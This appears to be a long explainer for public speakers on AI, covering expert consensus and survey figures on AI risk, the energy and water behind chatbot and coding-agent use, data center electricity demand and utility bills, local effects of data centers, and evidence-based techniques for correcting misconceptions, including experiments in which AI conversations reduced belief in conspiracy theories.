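Telling people that scientists agree is a standard method in climate communication. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about the consensus on climate change clearly corrected beliefs about what scientists think. But it had only a tiny effect on worry and didn't directly increase support for public action.

Two experiments have tried the method with AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports that messages about a consensus made people think there was more agreement among scientists, which was linked to more favorable beliefs, more hope and greater support for AI research. The effects on those outcomes were indirect. Because the messages promoted beneficial AI, the experiments can't show what a consensus message about danger would do.

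A consensus message about the probability of catastrophe would be false anyway. Experts also disagree about which risks to prioritize. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts were each asked to pick the three areas of risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists. False claims of agreement could also damage trust in the experts. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on an experiment with 2,545 Americans, found that consensus messages shape how people see climate scientists as well as climate change.

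Some narrower statements about agreement are accurate. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey also found that 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. A speaker who reports either of those last two results should report both. In addition, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

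A July 2026 letter about automated AI development needs similar care. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that all 1,134 signatories worked at companies building the most advanced AI, and that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the passages quoted by Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone can want those tools without wanting to slow AI down, so these passages don't support telling an audience that more than a thousand insiders want a slowdown. The signatories also chose to sign, so their number doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

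A listener may check the speaker's account with a chatbot, which will probably answer about 10%. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and the middle 90% of their estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a closer agreement than human experts have reached. These answers are far from independent, because the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

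## Explaining the energy and water behind one person's use

A speaker can estimate the electricity behind one person's AI use by multiplying the energy per request by the number of requests. Listeners can count their own requests, but the energy per request ranges from a fraction of a watt-hour for a short chatbot reply to hundreds of watt-hours for a large task given to an AI agent. The speaker should therefore ask what a listener uses AI for before quoting a figure.

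### One chatbot message

The best-documented figure comes from Google, which metered the machines that run its Gemini assistant. Elsworth and colleagues put the energy use of the median text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 Wh. The chips that run the model used 0.14 Wh and the rest of the server used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overhead in the building used another 0.02 Wh. The total leaves out training the model, the internet connection and the user's phone or laptop.

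In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) used a simulation instead. The researchers, all at Microsoft, started from published speeds for large open models on busy servers. They assumed a typical reply of 300 *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of a word on average. The median reply took 0.31 Wh, and the middle half took between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and for replies of 5,000 tokens the median rose to 3.91 Wh. The final version, published in the journal *Joule* in 2026, has the same 0.31 Wh median.

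Ostrovsky's July 2026 figure of 0.6 Wh includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. That share is partly guesswork, because it depends on how many messages people will send before the company retires the model.

The last column below shows how many messages a day would add 1% to the electricity use of an average American household.

| Estimate | Energy per message | What it counts | Messages for 1% |
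|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Servers, idle machines, building overhead | 1,210 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary reply | 0.31 Wh | Servers, building overhead | 940 |
| Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | Running the model and a share of developing it | 480 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long reasoning | 3.91 Wh | Servers, building overhead | 74 |

Listeners may distrust the first two sources, since Google and Microsoft both sell AI services. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusted them, as far as possible, to count the same parts of the system. Five of the estimates for a short reply from a mainstream chatbot fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. They came from Google, OpenAI's chief executive (who gave no method) and three separate research groups, one of them Microsoft's. These five agree closely, given that the full set of short-reply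 estimates differed a hundredfold, mostly because researchers studied models of different sizes or used different methods.

The household sum takes two lines:

29,000 Wh × 1% = 290 Wh

290 Wh ÷ 0.6 Wh ≈ 480 messages

Someone who sends ten messages a day uses 6 Wh, or 0.02% of the household's daily electricity. A family of four would use about 1% if each person sent 120 messages a day.

Google's lower figure is a poor choice for adding up a day's use because it is a median. Most replies are short and a few are very long, and the long ones barely affect the median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries take about 700,000 kWh, or 0.7 Wh each, which is over twice their own median. Long replies account for most of the difference, and spare machines and networking for the rest. If a tenth of the queries needed long reasoning, the average would be 1.7 Wh.

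A long attachment also increases the energy a message uses. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated in 2025 that a message with a long magazine article attached uses around 2.5 Wh and one with 200 pages almost 40 Wh, though follow-up questions don't use that energy again. Bahi gives 1.2 Wh for an image. The figure for a short video is 124 Wh, but it rests on three estimates for open models, ranging from 4.3 to 944 Wh, so a speaker can safely say only that video takes much more energy than a short text reply.

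### One job for an agent

That answer is still right for people who type questions into a chatbot. Ostrovsky reports that over 90% of American AI users use free chatbots, so the answer will apply to most of a library audience. It is wrong for people who give whole jobs to an agent.

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who works for the payments company Stripe, typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over eight weeks. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), he estimated that they took about 170 kWh of data center electricity, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh.

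170,000 Wh ÷ 1,138 ≈ 150 Wh per prompt

Hausfather typed about 20 prompts a day, which used 3 kWh, a tenth of what an average American household uses in a day. His average prompt used roughly 600 times Google's figure, although that figure is a median. Two of his prompts used as much electricity as 480 chatbot messages. If he had multiplied his prompts by a chatbot rate, he would have estimated about 0.3 kWh for all eight weeks.

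An agent's many model calls use so much energy because each one goes back over everything so far. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and descriptions of its tools. It opens a file, and the contents join the conversation. The model then reads the instructions, the request and the file before choosing the next step, which might be to run a test, and the test results join the conversation too. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the twelfth call reads 42,000 tokens, and the twelve calls together read:

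20,000 + 22,000 + … + 42,000 = 372,000 tokens

Doubling the number of calls to 24 would nearly triple the tokens the model reads, to just over a million. The number of tokens each call adds is invented, but the starting 20,000 is about what one Claude Code user found already loaded before he typed anything.

Hausfather's logs show the same pattern on a larger scale. His prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 each, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those were text the model had already processed, and only 0.4% were new text it wrote. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites an analysis that found a similar pattern in GitHub Copilot, another coding agent. The median request carried 68,000 tokens of context, compared with about 1,000 in an ordinary chat, and the model had already processed about 93% of the Copilot context.

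Re-reading text takes less energy than reading it the first time, because the computers store their earlier results and reuse them. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed that re-read text takes 10% of the energy of new text, because AI companies charge about 10% of the price for it, and he also tried 1% and 25% as limits. Prices also reflect business strategy, so they are a weak guide to energy use.

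The uncertainty may be wider than Hausfather's range. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) applied two methods to ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code use. A method that ignores re-reading gave about 10 kWh, and their own method, which counts it, gave about 250 kWh. They place their own figure at or towards the high end of the plausible range, and nobody has checked either method against a meter for conversations this long. That is about 10 Wh and 250 Wh per million tokens, compared with Hausfather's estimate of 53 Wh. Even at the lowest of these rates, his average prompt would have used about 28 Wh, more than a hundred times Google's median. A speaker can therefore be confident that heavy agent use takes far more energy than chat, but "600 times" is a rough estimate for one person.

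*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured the power used by an agent on their own machine. The agent, which ran on an open model, worked through 50 coding tasks while the computer drew about 1,400 watts on average. The power changed little from step to step, so the energy used depended mainly on how long the agent worked. At that rate, a ten-minute job would use about 230 Wh. But the machine served one agent at a time, whereas a commercial server splits its power among many customers.

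### Why two heavy users got different answers

Seven months earlier, Simon Couch, who also works in software, had estimated that the median Claude Code session used 41 Wh (*Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch, 2026). Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh. If a speaker quotes one of these figures, someone in the audience may bring up the other.

| | Couch | Hausfather, in The Climate Brink |
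|---|---|---|
| Model calls in the median session | 24 | Over 100 |
| Tokens in the median session | 592,000 | About 10 million |
| Energy in the median session | 41 Wh | About 600 Wh |
| Energy per million tokens | 69 Wh | About 60 Wh |
| Energy per day | 1,300 Wh (median) | 3,000 Wh (average) |

Hausfather and Couch used nearly the same rate to convert tokens to energy. Hausfather's sessions had about 17 times as many tokens because he ran large data analyses in which the main agent handed parts of the work to other agents. Couch ran smaller sessions, two or three at a time, for much of the day. Their daily energy totals therefore differ by a factor of only a little more than two, even though their energy use per session differs by a factor of 15.

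The similar rates don't confirm each other, because both men relied on Anthropic's prices and Hausfather used Couch's rates as one of his three methods. Couch calls his work "napkin math", but it passed a rough test. At his energy use per dollar spent, Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year would mean it used 85 million watts to run its models. Josh You of Epoch AI had estimated that the figure was above 80 million.

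Heavy users can cut their energy use by starting new sessions more often and sending simple jobs to a smaller model. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the text an agent re-reads at each step grew about fivefold over a long session but only 1.4-fold within a single task. They estimate that starting every task in a new session would have cut the engineer's energy use by up to about 60%. The real saving would be smaller, because the agent may have to look up information again. Hausfather estimates that using a smaller model cuts energy use per token by a factor of five to seven, though he doubts that restraint by a small number of heavy users will make much difference to AI's total energy use.

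### Water at the data center and at the power station

Many data centers evaporate water to cool their computers, and many of the power stations that supply them also use water. The water behind a prompt is the sum of the two. Litres per kilowatt-hour are the same as millilitres per watt-hour, which makes the arithmetic easy.

Google's 0.26 mL covers only the first part. Its researchers took the energy used by the computers, leaving out the building overhead, and multiplied it by the average for Google's data centers, 1.15 millilitres per watt-hour:

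(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 mL/Wh ≈ 0.25 mL

Rounding probably explains the small difference.

Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, worked out the second part. The calculation uses 4.52 millilitres per watt-hour, an average for the electricity that American data centers use, which Masley credits to Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. Masley also rounded Google's energy figure up to 0.3 Wh:

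0.3 Wh × 4.52 mL/Wh ≈ 1.4 mL

The two parts together come to about 1.6 mL, so a half-litre bottle would cover roughly 300 messages. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) updates the 2024 work, and speakers can check it for a newer average.

The amount of water depends heavily on the location. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes a data center that circulates its cooling water in a closed loop and evaporates none, so all the water behind its AI work is used at power stations. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, cites an American average of 0.36 mL of water per watt-hour at the data center, with a range of 0.1 to 9.0. Even at 9.0, a 0.3 Wh message would use about 4 mL in total, including the water used at power stations, so a bottle would cover more than 120 messages.

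People can also reasonably disagree about how much water to count for electricity, which is the larger part. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), a report from the think tank ITIF, puts it at about 12 times the water for cooling, including evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Those reservoirs may also store drinking water or prevent floods, so it isn't obvious how much of the evaporation to attribute to a data center that buys the power.

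The same sum gives a very different answer for an agent. With the American averages for both parts, Hausfather's average prompt comes to:

150 Wh × (4.52 + 0.36) mL/Wh ≈ 730 mL

That is a bottle and a half of water, nearly all of it used at power stations. Across his energy range, the amount could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 litres. So a speaker who answers the bottle-of-water claim by saying no prompt uses a bottle is probably wrong.

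### Comparisons for light, moderate and heavy users

The table below uses daily profiles from Bahi, with the range of estimates in brackets. The kettle is the 2,000-watt one that boils in three minutes. The water column includes both parts of the water use, calculated at the American averages.

| User | A day's use | Energy | Share of a household's 29 kWh | Same energy as running a kettle for | Water |
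|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 short chatbot replies | 1.7 Wh (0.8–5) | 0.006% | 3 seconds | 8 mL |
| Moderate | 20 short replies, 3 long reasoning replies | 21 Wh (7–122) | 0.07% | 38 seconds | 100 mL |
| Heavy | 20 short replies, 10 agent jobs | 1,510 Wh (600–2,920) | 5% | 45 minutes, or 15 boils | 7 litres |

These profiles don't include model development. Including it at Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh per message would raise the light user's total to 3 Wh, still only 0.01% of the household's electricity.

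The heavy row is much less certain than its range suggests, because its estimate for all ten agent jobs comes from Hausfather's logs. Couch's median session contained five typed messages, so each message took about 8 Wh. Ten jobs at 8 Wh each would bring the heavy user's day to under 100 Wh. Anyone who uses agents a lot can estimate their own use by multiplying their token count, which Claude Code records, by 50 or 60 Wh per million tokens.

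Masley puts the average American's water use at 1,600 litres a day, including the water used to produce food and electricity as well as water used at home. The heavy user's seven litres are about 0.5% of that. Hausfather calculated that a year of AI use at his own rate, twice that of the heavy user in the table, would produce about 8% of the emissions of a typical American gasoline car.

A spoken answer can fit both kinds of use into about twenty seconds:

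> "You'd have to type about 480 questions a day into a free chatbot to add 1% to a typical American home's electricity use. Giving a coding agent two big jobs a day could add that much. AI companies haven't published figures for agents, so the second estimate could be several times too high or too low."

Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* quotes AI researcher Sasha Luccioni as saying that a rigorous answer has to be a range. In a talk, giving a range also helps listeners see that the chatbot figure is well supported but the agent figure isn't.

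### Comparisons that mislead

Confusing watt-hours with kilowatt-hours makes a figure wrong by a factor of a thousand. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reported Hausfather's average of 150 watt-hours per prompt as a median of 150 kilowatt-hours, which would run an average American home for five days. The same article said his heavy use took a little more energy than running an electric dryer for a year. A reader could have caught the error by comparing the two figures, since 1,138 prompts at 150 kWh each would supply 16 homes for a year.

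Old figures can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Many people have heard that a chatbot question takes ten times as much energy as a Google search, and Patkar and colleagues used nearly that ratio in their survey. The ratio fits a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for ChatGPT and the 0.3 Wh that Google published for a search in 2009. Oviedo and colleagues call the 2023 estimate outdated, partly because it ignored *batching*, in which a server works on many people's requests at once. The search figure is even older, so nobody can give a reliable current ratio. Google's reassuring figure of 0.24 Wh for the median prompt is getting old too. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, or about 8 Wh. Because the figure can change that fast, writers should include its date when they quote it.

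Two accurate figures can make a false comparison if they count different things. Google compared its 0.26 mL of water with earlier estimates of up to 50 mL, but the 50 mL included water used at power stations and Google's figure didn't. As Masley points out, the earlier study's American average was 16.9 mL, and a fair comparison would have put Google's prompt at about a tenth of that. The news article that criticized Google for this didn't give the full figure. The same problem arises with energy. In the metered experiment with a coding agent, a meter on the graphics chips alone would have missed about 44% of the electricity the computer used.

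The last mistake is to treat every prompt as the same amount of AI use. Hausfather compares this to measuring driving by the number of trips rather than by distance. Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference* suggests measuring energy per completed task instead. By that measure, an agent that finishes a job in one 30 Wh request uses half the energy of a chatbot that needs a hundred messages at 0.6 Wh each, although the agent uses 50 times as much energy per prompt. A speaker can apply this to a listener's work by asking what the AI produced that day and how many attempts it took.

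## Explaining data centers, electricity bills and local effects

Someone who has just heard that a chatbot message uses a fraction of a watt-hour may ask why companies are planning so many power plants. A speaker can start with a sum. In 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and its chief executive put the average prompt at 0.34 Wh:

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 850 million Wh a day

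850 million Wh ÷ 24 h ≈ 35 million W

That is 35 megawatts (MW), or 0.035 gigawatts (GW). A large data center built for AI can draw more than 100 MW, according to the International Energy Agency, so about a third of one could have answered every ChatGPT prompt. But AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts. Even if the total is only 20 GW, ChatGPT's prompts would account for less than 0.2% of it.

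The calculation could be wrong by a factor of five without changing that conclusion. If a tenth of the prompts needed long reasoning, the Microsoft researchers' average of 1.7 Wh per prompt would give about 180 MW. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 IEA report, includes a similar calculation. If simple AI queries replaced every ordinary internet search in the world, they would use less than 1% of the electricity data centers use today.

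### What fills the gap

Training probably accounts for less than half of AI's electricity use. Smith and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assume that training took about 35% of the power used by American AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. They based those shares on information from one market research firm. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Experiments and abandoned models take even more. At the three companies Epoch AI examined, final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing for research and development.

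Most of the remaining power goes to running models, and much of that is for work other than short chats, such as making videos or running agents. If each agent user consumed 3 kWh a day, which is Hausfather's rate and an average of 125 watts, about 280,000 of them would draw as much power as all of ChatGPT's prompts did in 2025. Nobody outside the companies can say how many such users there are, because no one publishes full statistics on how people use AI. There is also no good public breakdown for other services, such as the AI summaries above search results.

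Idle servers also use electricity. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 the servers answering users will run at 20% of their computing capacity on average, and that an idle server draws 20% of its maximum power. Raising both assumptions to 30% adds about a fifth to their forecast of all data center electricity use. They found hardly any measurements that could show which figures are right.

A speaker can therefore say with confidence that short chats are a small part of the total, but can't give exact shares for the rest.

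### Keeping data centers apart from AI

Data centers also store photos, stream films and process bank payments, so a figure for data centers overstates AI's electricity use. The table gives national and world totals in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours. The world figures come from the IEA. *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives the world total used to calculate the 2025 percentage. The American totals come from Smith and colleagues, and the estimate for AI in mid-2026 comes from Ostrovsky.

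| | All data centers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 | 485 TWh, 1.7% of electricity | No separate total |
| World, growth in 2025 | 17% | 50% at AI-focused data centers |
| World, 2030 forecast | 950 TWh, about 3% | Triple the 2025 level at AI-focused data centers |
| United States, latest estimate | 192 TWh, 4.7% (2024) | A few percent (mid-2026) |
| United States, 2030 forecast | 649 TWh, 11.8% | About 6.5% for AI servers, before cooling |

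The 12% forecast for 2030, which has a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, covers all American data centers. A speaker who says that AI will use 12% of American electricity therefore nearly doubles the forecast for AI servers. In 2025 the IEA forecast only about 430 TWh for American data centers in 2030, using a broadly similar method. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about how many chips companies will buy. Dividing their American forecast by the IEA's world forecast would suggest that the United States will have about two-thirds of the world's data center demand, which neither source predicts.

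Shares of growth can also mislead. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) reported an IEA analysis in which data centers account for about half of the growth in U.S. electricity demand to 2030. Smith and colleagues expect a third, even though they forecast more electricity for data centers than the IEA did in 2025. Their share is lower because they compare their forecast with an industry forecast in which other demand also grows quickly, by 24% in six years.

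Data centers produce about 0.4% of the world's carbon dioxide, based on IEA figures of 180 million tonnes for data centers and 41.6 billion tonnes worldwide, reported in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). AI's share is smaller still. The IEA expects data center emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. That percentage is higher mostly because it leaves out emissions from cars, factories and other sources.

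### Why planned capacity exceeds expected use

The American forecast of 649 TWh equals an average of 74 GW. But Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers would need grid connections for about 148 GW, because on average they use only around half of their connection capacity. The rest covers maintenance, backup and busy periods. Ostrovsky reports Epoch AI's projection that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the current trend continues. An audience may have heard any of these numbers, so the speaker should say whether a figure is average use, connection capacity or an extrapolated trend.

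Some planned data centers will never open. In Britain, 140 proposed data centers could together need 50 GW, according to the IET, an engineers' institution. That is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. In the eastern United States, utilities have already cut their forecasts for data centers and other large customers. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that a planned purchase of extra generating capacity could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW.

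### How data centers can lower or raise bills

Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and power plants and sells a billion kWh, so it has to charge 10 cents per kWh to cover that cost. A new data center buys another 100 million kWh. If the existing equipment can supply it, the cost per kWh falls to 9.1 cents for everyone. If the utility has to spend another $20 million a year and spreads that expense evenly, the cost per kWh rises to 10.9 cents. The effect on bills therefore depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and who pays for new equipment.

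Until 2025, many states looked more like the first case. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley study that found that states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use an especially large share of electricity, often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This doesn't prove that data centers kept prices down, since companies may have chosen states where power was already cheap and plentiful.

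The second case looks more like recent events on the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. Monitoring Analytics (2026), the grid's independent market monitor, reported that the total cost of wholesale power was 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Share of the rise |
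|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $54.67 | $97.56 | 73% |
| Capacity | $3.57 | $17.78 | 24% |
| Transmission and other costs | $19.54 | $21.19 | 3% |
| Total | $77.78 | $136.53 | 100% |

Ostrovsky reports that data centers contributed up to a quarter of the rise. That figure is probably the share this table attributes to capacity charges, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. "Up to" is reasonable because data centers didn't cause the whole increase in these charges. But their total contribution could be more than a quarter, because they can also push up energy and transmission costs. Utility Dive (2026) notes that the monitor's estimates of data centers' effect leave out those costs.

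Most of the rise came from energy prices. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* reports that the monitor blamed mainly fuel costs, transmission bottlenecks and the ability of some sellers to charge more when the grid was under strain. Energy costs were exceptionally high in January, at $155 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 in March. A speaker can avoid giving one winter too much weight by using the half-year figures in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The total cost of wholesale power rose 50%, to $114.50, and data centers' effect on capacity charges accounted for $11.11 of that, or 9.7%.

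PJM sets capacity charges through advance auctions based on forecasts of peak demand, so customers can pay for data centers that nobody has built. Utility Dive reported that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the costs from the December 2025 auction, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built. Average demand on the grid rose only 3.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026). Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centers but relies less on forecasts when setting prices.

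PJM replied that its prices accurately reflected supply and demand. PJM executive Souder (2026) wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that most new, rapidly growing demand comes from data centers and other very large customers. The monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction so that other customers don't pay for it. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates had asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast.

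The Berkeley finding and the monitor's can both be right. Berkeley studied retail prices across the states up to 2025, while the monitor studied wholesale prices on one grid, PJM, in 2026, after forecasts of new demand had driven up capacity charges. Both findings apply to Virginia, which had many data centers during the earlier period and is on PJM's grid. A household there may have benefited at first and may be paying more now.

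A 76% rise in wholesale costs does not mean a 76% rise in household bills, which also cover other costs, such as local power lines. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* mistakenly reported the wholesale increase as a rise of up to 76% on utility bills. How much of a wholesale increase reaches households depends on utilities and state commissions, as Industrial Info Resources explains. ComEd, the largest electric utility in Illinois, estimated that a PJM auction held in 2025 would add $2 to $3 a month to the average household bill.

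The monitor's half-year figure gives a rough estimate for the region. An average American household uses about 870 kWh, or 0.87 megawatt-hours, a month:

0.87 × $11.11 ≈ $10 a month

That estimate assumes utilities pass on the full cost and charge every customer the same amount per kWh. It is higher than ComEd's figure partly because it covers the effect of more than one auction. States can change who pays. Tom's Hardware reports that Oregon requires sites using 20 MW or more to cover their share of costs, and that the state's largest utility raised data centers' bills by 30%.

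### Air, water and noise near a site

National averages are little help to someone who lives next to a data center. In Memphis, xAI quickly installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the data center where it trained Grok 4. Ostrovsky cites an analysis for *TIME* in which University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in nearby neighborhoods afterwards. This gas can aggravate lung disease, though the spike doesn't show how many people became ill.

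A data center that takes its power from the grid doesn't pollute its neighborhood in the same way, though a power plant supplying it may pollute elsewhere. On-site gas generation is likely to become more common. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of it could power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Companies use it to avoid a long wait for a grid connection. To supply a data center reliably, they have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs. Residents therefore have reason to ask how many turbines a site will have and what pollution controls its permit requires.

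The effect on water depends on the cooling system and the local supply. A 100 MW data center running at full power uses 2.4 million kWh a day. At EPRI's American average of 0.36 litres per kWh, it would use about 860,000 litres of cooling water a day, and EPRI's full range would put the figure anywhere from 240,000 to 21.6 million litres. Even the lowest figure might strain the supply of a town that depends on a shrinking aquifer, though a large river might easily provide the highest. Systems that cool by evaporation need the most water in hot weather, when a dry area may have the least to spare. Cooling without evaporation saves water on site but usually takes more electricity.

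Noise is even more local. Cooling fans can run day and night, and turbines or backup generators may add to it. Standard decibel readings give little weight to low-pitched hums, so a site can meet its noise limit and still keep people awake. Residents can ask what noise level is expected at the nearest home at night, including low frequencies, and can ask for measurements after the site opens.

### What drives the opposition

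The November 2026 votes in at least 38 US jurisdictions to limit or ban data centers followed a rapid expansion. Hatfield reports that the country had more than 3,000 operating data centers in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. About 89% of those operating were within five miles of another, so some communities live with the combined effects of several sites.

Masley reviewed polls to find out why people object to data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that he attributed the opposition to "object-level local environmental and economic harms", such as higher bills, and found that general views of AI and party loyalty mattered little. Pew's August survey fits that account, since people were most negative about data centers' effects on the environment, home energy costs and nearby quality of life.

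Polls can't fully show what motivates people. Someone who dislikes AI companies may find it easier to complain about noise, and a national sample may not resemble the people who voted in those 38 places. But on this evidence, a speaker has no reason to assume that opponents are against technology or have been misled by the bottle-of-water claim. Someone can know how little energy a prompt uses and still object to gas turbines near a school.

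### A two-minute answer

The speaker should look up the local proposal before the event, because the answer depends on it. This version is for a town where a company has proposed a data center:

> "Chatbot messages are a small part of the demand. In 2025, all of ChatGPT's prompts together needed about a third of the power that one large AI data center can draw. AI worldwide draws hundreds of times more than those prompts did. Some of that goes to training and research, and some to making videos or running agents that do long jobs, but companies don't publish the exact split. Data centers of all kinds used about 5% of American electricity in 2024. Berkeley researchers expect about 12% in 2030, with AI responsible for more than half of that. The effect on your bill depends on where you live. Some states with many data centers have had smaller price rises than average, but on the grid that runs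 from New Jersey to Illinois, data centers made up about a tenth of the wholesale price in early 2026. Your utility and state regulators decide how much of a cost like that reaches you. The effects on air, water and noise depend on the site. For the data center proposed here, I'd ask who pays for the new power lines and power plants, whether it will burn gas on site, how much water it will use on the hottest day, and how loud it will be at the nearest house at night. It's reasonable to want those answers in writing before anyone approves it. You know this town better than I do, and you might get good answers and still not want it here, or decide that the tax revenue is worth it."

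A speaker who has found any of the four answers should give the answer instead of the question and name its source. If the figure is the developer's estimate, residents can ask the council to make that figure a condition of the permit.

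## Correcting a false claim without creating another

However well a speaker explains water use, someone in the audience will probably still believe that writing one email with ChatGPT uses a bottle of water. After a correction, the listener may keep the false belief, or may drop it and wrongly conclude that AI's energy and water use doesn't matter at all. Psychologists have studied the first problem for decades and the second much less, though a speaker can easily cause it by citing reassuring figures.

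### Four steps and the evidence for them

Lewandowsky, Cook, Ecker and colleagues (2020), in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, recommend stating the fact, naming the false claim once, explaining why it misleads, and stating the fact again. For the belief that a chatbot follows rules, a correction might go like this:

> "A chatbot predicts text from patterns it learned in training. It doesn't follow rules that programmers wrote, though many people think it does. That's a natural guess, since most ordinary software works that way."

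The alternative explanation is the best-supported part of a correction. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did so when the reports also gave another cause, arson. People seem to hold on to a discredited explanation when they have nothing to replace it with, so just saying "That's not true" is a weak correction.

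*Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation* (Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky, 2017) found that corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim. Some older advice was to avoid mentioning the claim, because people tend to believe things that sound familiar, but listeners probably need the reminder to see which of their beliefs the speaker is correcting. Mentioning it once is enough, and a speaker has no reason to raise a false claim that nobody in the room has heard.

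The order of a correction's parts matters less than the handbook might suggest. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared several orders in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* and found little difference between them, as long as the correction had the key ingredients. Starting with the fact is still sensible, because some people only listen to the first sentence. There is less direct evidence for repeating it at the end, but doing so takes only a few seconds.

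Some speakers avoid correcting people because they have heard of the *backfire effect*, in which a correction strengthens the false belief. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) found this effect among American conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Other researchers have struggled to find more examples. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, including the polarized issues most likely to produce the effect, and no correction backfired.

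A correction is more likely to do too little. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) summarize earlier reviews as showing that corrections have modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers. One of those reviews, Chan and Albarracín (2023), found that correcting false claims about science had an average effect small enough to be due to chance. Corrections worked better when they were detailed, and also when the subject wasn't politically polarized.

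### What changed the minds of conspiracy believers

AI systems have done much better than most human debunkers. In experiments published in 2024, conversations with AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults, to find out why.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. An AI system restated the belief in one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the standard version, the AI then argued against the belief with reasons and evidence, and the participant rated it again. The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

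| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

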